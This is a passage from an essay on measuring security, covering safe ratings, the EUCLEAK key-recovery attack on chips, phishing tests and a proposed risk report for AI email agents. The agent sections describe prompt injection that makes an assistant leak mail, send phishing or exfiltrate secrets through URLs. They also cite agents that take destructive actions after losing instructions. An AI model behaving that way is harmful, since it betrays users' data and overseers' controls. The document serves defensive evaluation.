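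The ratings are still useful for comparing safes and planning other defences. If an alarm brings guards within ten minutes, a TL-30 safe leaves a 20-minute margin against the attack in the test. But the rating covers only force. Most commercial safes have a type of combination lock that a practised person can usually open in 30 to 60 minutes by feeling for tiny imperfections, without leaving a trace. The rules for TL-15 and TL-30 accept such locks.

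Blaze argues that measurement works better for safes than for computers because people have studied physical security for much longer and understand the materials well. Someone who finds a software flaw can often use it against thousands of computers with little extra effort, while a burglar must drill through each safe separately.

### Smart-card chips and EUCLEAK

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products, including the chips in bank cards and passports. Independent laboratories attack the chips and score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs, with more points for harder attacks (Joint Interpretation Library, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*, 2024). On the scale given by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association, a chip whose easiest known attack scores 31 or more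 counts as resistant to attackers with "high" potential. A chip that scores 25 to 30 resists only attackers with "moderate" potential, and one that scores 15 or less gets no rating.

The laboratories score how hard an attack is to find and how hard it is to repeat, then add the two scores. Suppose the attack on one chip scores 26 for finding and 6 for repeating, and the attack on a second chip scores 10 and 22. Both total 32, so the chips get the same rating. But if someone publishes both attacks, the first chip becomes much easier to break than the second.

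Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, revealed a flaw that these laboratories had missed in chips from Infineon, a major manufacturer. Among the affected products was the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when logging in. The device does this by signing a message. For each signature, the chip chooses a new secret number *k* and computes:

*s* = *k*⁻¹ × (*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *N*

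Here *d* is the permanent secret key, *h* is a digest of the message, *r* is a number derived from *k*, and *N* is a fixed public number. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Rearranging the equation gives:

*d* = *r*⁻¹ × (*k* × *s* − *h*) mod *N*

An attacker can know everything on the right except *k*, so learning *k* for a single signature reveals the permanent key. The time the chip took to calculate *k*⁻¹ depended on the numbers involved. Roche measured these timing differences with an electromagnetic probe and used them to recover the key and clone the device.

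The attack takes a few minutes with the opened device, followed by about a day of computing. Roche estimated that the basic equipment costs about €10,000. The oscilloscope used for the YubiKey measurements added about €30,000, but Roche was confident that the cheaper one would have been good enough.

Laboratories had evaluated chips with the vulnerable code about 80 times between 2010 and 2024, at the two highest of five levels. If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. So either each evaluation had a much smaller chance of finding it, or the evaluations tended to miss the same things. The second explanation is plausible, because the chips used related code and Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on their method of calculating *k*⁻¹. Later passes may therefore have added little to the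 evidence from the first few.

The certificates still had some value. Roche worked intermittently for two years to develop the attack, which requires physical access to the device. NinjaLab, Roche's company, says logging in with an affected device is still safer than not using one, since these devices are mainly meant to stop phishing. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had replaced Infineon's code before Roche published the flaw. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's certification authority later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with updated software.

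Later attackers do not have to repeat Roche's two years of research. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group took on a request to reproduce the attack, starting from Roche's published research.

### Phishing tests on hospital staff

Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many click. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received one such email a month for eight months. Across ten emails, the share who clicked ranged from 1.8% for one about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy.

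To test training, the hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four groups that received training after clicking or to a group that received none. Trained employees clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Click rates for the most and least effective emails differed by 29 points, about 17 times as much.

A hospital could therefore send the vacation email in January and the password email in December and report that its failure rate fell from 30.8% to 1.8%, even if its staff had learned nothing. Dameff (2025), one of the researchers, says in the presentation *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* that whoever controls the lures controls the failure rate.

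The choice of email also affected how useful the training looked. When the email warned about a login, 3.4% of untrained employees clicked, compared with about 1.1% of trained ones, so training seemed to prevent two-thirds of clicks. For the vacation email, 31.0% of untrained employees clicked, and the four trained groups ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%. Ho and colleagues could separate the effect of training from the effect of the email because they sent the same emails to trained and untrained staff. Some earlier studies had no untrained group, so the falling click rates they reported could have come from less convincing emails.

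The number of attempts mattered too. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once.

These results cast doubt on Marsh McLennan's finding that companies with yearly phishing tests had fewer incidents. Since training made so little difference in the hospital, much of that gap may be a selection effect. The hospital experiment can't settle this, because the untrained employees also received the fake emails, which may have made them more alert.

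### What a successful or failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker failed with the resources it used. Herley made the same point about security claims in general. When scores are interpreted, one success should therefore outweigh any number of failures. Averaging Roche's success with the 80 evaluations that missed the flaw would give an attack success rate of about 1%, although all the chips were vulnerable. Password researchers avoided this mistake by using the lowest guess number from any of their cracking tools.

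*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's strength as a price, the "cost to break", which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in the system. If a company buys a working attack on a rival's product for $5,000, that product's cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same attack. Schechter argues that if the company offers $20,000 for each new flaw in its own product and fixes every reported flaw until the reports stop, its product's cost to break is at least $20,000.

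The evidence for the $5,000 limit is stronger than the evidence for the $20,000 limit, because the $5,000 purchase proves that someone could break the rival's product. The $20,000 limit depends on the absence of further reports, so it holds only if capable people knew about the reward, had enough time and would have claimed it. A lack of reports can be misleading, as the EUCLEAK flaw went unreported for 14 years. Still, it is better evidence after a large, well-publicised reward than after a brief test by one firm.

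The conditions of a successful attack also matter. Roche's attack does not show that someone could copy the key over the internet, and an employee who clicks a link has not necessarily given away a password.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the tester closely matches the best attacker the system will face. The best automated attacks guessed passwords about as well as professionals did, so a password that survived them was probably strong against guessing. People who test safes use the best tools available, and those tools change slowly. Chip laboratories looked for known kinds of attack and missed a new one. Many tests of AI agents used attacks written before the model or defence existed, so the failure of those attacks proved very little.

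### When to use each kind of measure

Checking a system's features usually takes less effort than carrying out a serious attack. Features can also be used to score systems that nobody has attacked yet and flaws that have just been published. They are also more useful for repairs, because a scan that finds an unpatched server identifies what to fix, while an attack success rate of 12% does not.

But a list of features cannot show how much each one matters. Schechter adds that counting security features encourages companies to copy each other's features, and that rushing to add poorly tested ones can make a product less secure. Evidence from outcomes can show how much weight to give each feature. EPSS gets its weights from records of past exploitation, and some password-cracking programs get theirs from leaked passwords. Good measures of both kinds therefore combine features with evidence of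 how people or attackers behave.

Scores built from a system's features and fitted to past outcomes are better than attack-based measures for decisions about many similar systems with a long history of attacks. They suit a security team deciding which of thousands of flaws to fix, or an insurer setting prices for thousands of companies. They are also more practical for a buyer who has no permission to attack a supplier's network. Without outcome data, features work better as a checklist than as a score.

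Test attacks are better for checking whether a particular defence works and for assessing new kinds of system with few recorded incidents, such as AI agents. They are also good for comparing two systems, provided both face equally capable attackers with the same budget. They are most informative when attempts require few resources, success is easy to recognise and the testers are as skilled as the attackers the system will face.

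If the two kinds of evidence conflict, evaluators should go by the worse result. A company whose server passes every check still has a problem if testers break in. If testers fail to break into a server that lacks an important patch, the company should install the patch anyway.

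## What a measure of agent risk would need

A company deciding whether to let an AI agent handle its email needs to know how often attackers would succeed and how much damage they could do. None of the nine scores gives both, but their failures show what a better measure would include. The table lists ten requirements, each with a failure that explains it and a way for a buyer to check whether a risk report meets it.

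| Requirement | Failure that explains it | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| A named harm and deployment: model, harness, tools and permissions | Safeguards cut one model's attack success rate in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5% | The description matches the agent on sale |
| A named attacker with a budget | Which of two password rules was stronger depended on how many guesses the attacker could make | The report gives the attacker's knowledge, access, time and computing power |
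| Attacks renewed against the current defence | New attacks raised one agent's rate from 11% to 81% | Testers wrote the attacks after the last change to the defence |
| Success shown as a curve over attempts | One model's rate rose from 4.7% at one attempt to 63.0% at 100 | Testers measured each point instead of calculating it from the first |
| Damage reported apart from likelihood | A harmless email and a ransom demand each counted as one success | Each harm has its own line |
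| Stated uncertainty | Ten of 12 models tied at zero after 50 test cases each | The report gives the number of trials and a range |
| Usefulness beside safety | An agent that opens no files has a rate of zero | The agent did ordinary tasks with the same defences switched on |
| An independent scorer, free to publish | A contractor reported 104 points and its consultant found −142 | The report says who paid and who could block or cut it |
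| An expiry date tied to changes in the agent | Attackers entered Target's network two months after it passed its audit | The report lists the changes that end its validity |
| Checks against real incidents | Researchers first compared CVSS with attacks ten years after its launch | The scorer publishes old scores beside later incidents |

Naming the deployment means describing the whole agent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, but that testing a complete agent is still expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The description should also cover the people and software watching the agent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on these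 controls as on the model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

A test report should expire when the agent gets a new model, tool or permission, because the testers attacked a different agent from the one now in use. It should also expire on a set date, because attackers keep learning even if the agent stays the same.

### An agent that reads and sends email

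Suppose an assistant reads a user's incoming email, searches the mailbox and sends replies. The harm to measure is theft, where a stranger's email makes the assistant send confidential messages to an outside address. The attacker is a criminal who knows which product the user's company uses, can buy a copy to practise on and has a week to work on the attack. Testers playing this attacker set up 300 scenarios with different mailboxes and user requests and send one hostile message in each, and the assistant resists all 300.

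Even after 300 trials without a success, the true success rate may be above zero. If it is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. Statisticians usually rule out a rate only if it would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so rates below about 1% remain possible. A shortcut called the rule of three gives this upper limit as about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* trials without a success.

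At a rate of 1%, 10,000 hostile messages would compromise the assistant about 100 times. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the testers would need about 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 trials without a single success. If one attack succeeded, the upper limit on the rate would rise to about 1.6 in 100,000, and the testers would need about 474,000 trials in total, with no further successes, to bring it back to 1 in 100,000.

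Skilled people cannot write that many attacks. At ten minutes each, 300,000 messages would take one person about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. A program could write them, but in the tests of published defences, human contestants broke scenarios that the search program could not. So testers can show a very low rate only against a weaker attacker than the one they worry about.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 messages were 30 versions of each of ten attacks, and all versions of an attack succeeded or failed together, the testers in effect ran only ten trials. The true rate could then be as high as 26%.

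A real attacker would also keep trying. Suppose the testers revise each message after seeing how the assistant responds, and succeed in 6 of the 300 scenarios within ten attempts and in 24 within 100. Their success rate then rises from 0% at one attempt to 2% at ten and 8% at 100, so the perfect result at one attempt is a poor guide to how the assistant would fare against an attacker with a week to try.

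### Limiting what the agent can send

Some safeguards limit harm regardless of the attack success rate. Suppose an attacker wants to send phishing emails in the user's name to the user's 5,000 contacts outside the company. Without a sending limit, the assistant could email all of them within minutes. If the company's mail server limits the assistant to 20 outside addresses in any 24 hours, and someone reviews its sent mail every 24 hours, then at most 20 outsiders can receive a phishing email between reviews, even if every attack on the assistant succeeds.

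The measure should therefore treat a feature of the agent as a limit on damage. AIVSS instead adds features up as points, with no data to show how much each should count. A limit of 20 recipients doesn't need a weight. Testers can check it by replacing the model with a simple program that tries to send as much as it can, which is the worst a hijacked model could do. This check may miss a flaw in the mail server, but testers don't have to guess what attackers will write.

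A limit on an agent's actions has to be set outside the model, for example by a rule in the mail server, so that it stays in force even if the model loses its instructions. When an agent's working memory fills up, its software summarises the older material, and Li and colleagues warn that this can silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions, and they found no benchmark that tests for the problem.

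Each limit works only against particular harms. A cap of 20 addresses does little to prevent theft, because a thief needs only one address to receive the whole mailbox. Requiring a person to approve every new outside address would help more, if people read the requests before approving them. The testers also have to list every way data can leave. If the assistant could open web pages, it could leak a password by including it in the URL of a page on the thief's website, and the password would never pass through the mail server.

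### The report on one page

With invented figures, the report on this assistant could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Email assistant 4.1, with its model and harness named; reads and searches mail, sends replies, has no browser |
| Attacker | Knows the product and its defences; has one week and 100 attempts per scenario |
| Attacks | Written for version 4.1 and revised after each failure |
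| Success in stealing mail, in 300 scenarios | 0% after 1 attempt (could be up to 1%); 2% after 10 (up to 4%); 8% after 100 (up to 11%) |
| Most damage between daily reviews | Theft: the whole mailbox. Phishing: 20 outside recipients |
| Usefulness | Completes 88% of ordinary email tasks with defences on, 91% with them off |
| Tester | Outside laboratory, paid by the developer, which could remove the text of working attacks but could not block publication |
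| Expiry | 90 days after the test, or at any change of model, harness, tools or permissions |
| Known incidents | 3 confirmed compromises in 40,000 mailbox-months |

A law firm would probably reject this assistant, or accept it only if a person approved each new outside address, because a theft could expose every client's secrets. A shop that uses a separate mailbox for questions about opening hours might accept it as it is. An overall score would not show this difference.

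### Existing proposals

Li and colleagues found that 26 of the 45 benchmarks and related tools they catalogued left out basic facts, such as the number of tasks. They propose that every new agent safety benchmark should report at least eight things:

- the threat model and how much authority the agent has
- how realistic the test environment is
- a joint measure of safety and usefulness
- how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
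- harm weighted by severity
- variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how the developers checked any AI judge
- how closely the scores follow general capability.

The one-page report should include the list's items on realism and judges, since both affect how far a buyer can trust the success rates. The list does not require renewed attacks, a curve over attempts, an independent scorer or an expiry date. These omissions are understandable because the list is meant for benchmarks, which test many models on the same tasks, rather than for reports on a single product.

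Weighting harms by severity is better than ignoring severity, but the weights can decide which agent looks safer, as the benchmark weights did for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Reporting each harm separately leaves the weighting to the buyer, who knows how much damage each would do.

So far in 2026, the US government has asked how to measure agent security and proposed terms for describing attacks. In January, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, asked in a Federal Register notice (2026) for case studies and recommendations that could inform guidelines on measuring and improving agent security. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until December 18. It classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Testers could use these terms to describe attackers consistently, which would make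 their results easier to compare, but they would still need a way to measure a rate.

### Evidence from real incidents

Checking scores against incidents is the hardest requirement to meet, because few organisations have to report what goes wrong with their agents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report incidents.

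These laws are aimed at disasters. California's definition includes loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An assistant that forwards a company's invoices to a thief falls far below that threshold. The model's developer also has to make the report, but the company using the assistant is more likely to discover the theft. California exempts individual reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, so buyers will not be able to match incidents to products.

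NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that organisations training or testing highly capable agents notify the government of incidents and share information publicly. This voluntary guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or controls. The definition excludes actions directed by an adversary, so it doesn't cover prompt injection, such as an attacker hijacking an email assistant.

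Even a complete list of incidents would need a denominator. Suppose one assistant has 12 known compromises and another has 3. If the first runs in 60,000 mailboxes and the second in 5,000, the first has 0.2 compromises per 1,000 mailboxes and the second has 0.6, three times the rate. The number of hostile messages would be a better denominator, because some companies attract more attacks than others. But nobody can count them all, because that would take software that recognises every hostile message, and such software could also be used to block them.

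Incident counts also miss thefts that nobody notices. A company can make its own count more complete by planting a fake password in a mailbox and watching for anyone who tries to use it.

Insurers could supply part of what the laws leave out. They know how many customers they cover, so they can calculate how often claims occur, and before paying a claim they can ask what the agent was allowed to do. The insurers behind the AIUC-1 certificate, for example, could publish claim rates for agents with different permissions and test results. The data would still omit losses that customers never discover or that are too small to claim for, and selection effects would complicate comparisons.

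The insurer would also need many customers. Suppose 1% of customers whose agents test well file a claim each year, compared with 2% of customers whose agents test badly. With 1,000 customers in each group, the insurer would expect 10 claims from the first group and 20 from the second, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With 5,000 in each group, it would expect 50 and 100 claims, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce.

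By the time those claims arrive, developers may have replaced the models involved. Claims data will therefore be more useful for judging lasting features, such as whether a person approves new addresses, than for judging a particular model.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators more access in late 2026. These evaluators mostly study whether models misbehave on their own, but the terms they work under show what an evaluator needs to be independent.

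Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

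The terms of an earlier review were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication. It did not, and it removed nothing.

The value and the limits of the new terms were clear within weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Publishing that disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found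 most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions about risk, but they have to trust its judgment of the removed evidence.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week pilot in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will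 give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

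Critics say the evaluators' access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx says talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

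The developer of an email agent has good reason to withhold the text of a working attack until it has fixed the weakness, because the text would help criminals. But buyers need to know the number of attacks, their success rates and the agent's permissions, and these details are much less useful to criminals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to rely on auditors' verdicts about losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Prompt injection is easier to measure because a tester can see whether the mail left the mailbox. One laboratory could therefore publish figures that another could try to reproduce.

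Payment is a harder problem. Transluce works unpaid, but few laboratories could test thousands of commercial agents without pay. Insurers could choose and pay the testers, or developers could pay into a shared fund that assigns testers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has set a December 15 target for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

### Cost and the demand for one number

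A buyer comparing 30 products may not have time to read 30 reports and may not understand confidence intervals. Testing is also expensive, and the Pentagon suspended outside assessments of its contractors partly because of the cost. These are arguments for using a rough score when nobody would order or read a careful report.

The cost argument is weaker for agents than for contractors, because thousands of customers may use the same agent. If a test costs $200,000 and 2,000 customers share the cost, each pays $100. Customers who change the permissions would have to check the damage limits again, but that part of the test is cheap. Testers can also skip much of the work when the damage limits are tight. If an assistant can only draft replies, and a person reads and sends each one, the company has less need to know whether the success rate is 1% or 1 in 100,000.

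Frequent updates are a more serious problem, because some developers change their agents every week and a full round of new attacks each time would be impractical. After small changes, testers could rerun the old attacks to detect any loss of protection, and reserve new attacks for changes to the model, tools or permissions. Testers would sometimes miss a weakness that a small change introduced, which is another reason for the calendar date.

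It is reasonable to want a short rating, and the ratings used for safes are a good model. "TL-30" is as easy to read as a grade, but it refers to a published test that fixes the time, the tools and the point of attack. A label for the email assistant could read "Mail theft: 8% at 100 attempts; whole mailbox at risk; expires in March". Buyers could sort products by the percentage for the harm they care about, then read the full reports for the two or three they might buy.

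A single score for all harms would be shorter still, but it would have to combine theft with phishing, and the law firm and the shop would need different weights. If a buyer insists on one answer, the tester can ask which harms matter and what level of each is acceptable, then pass or fail the agent for that buyer.
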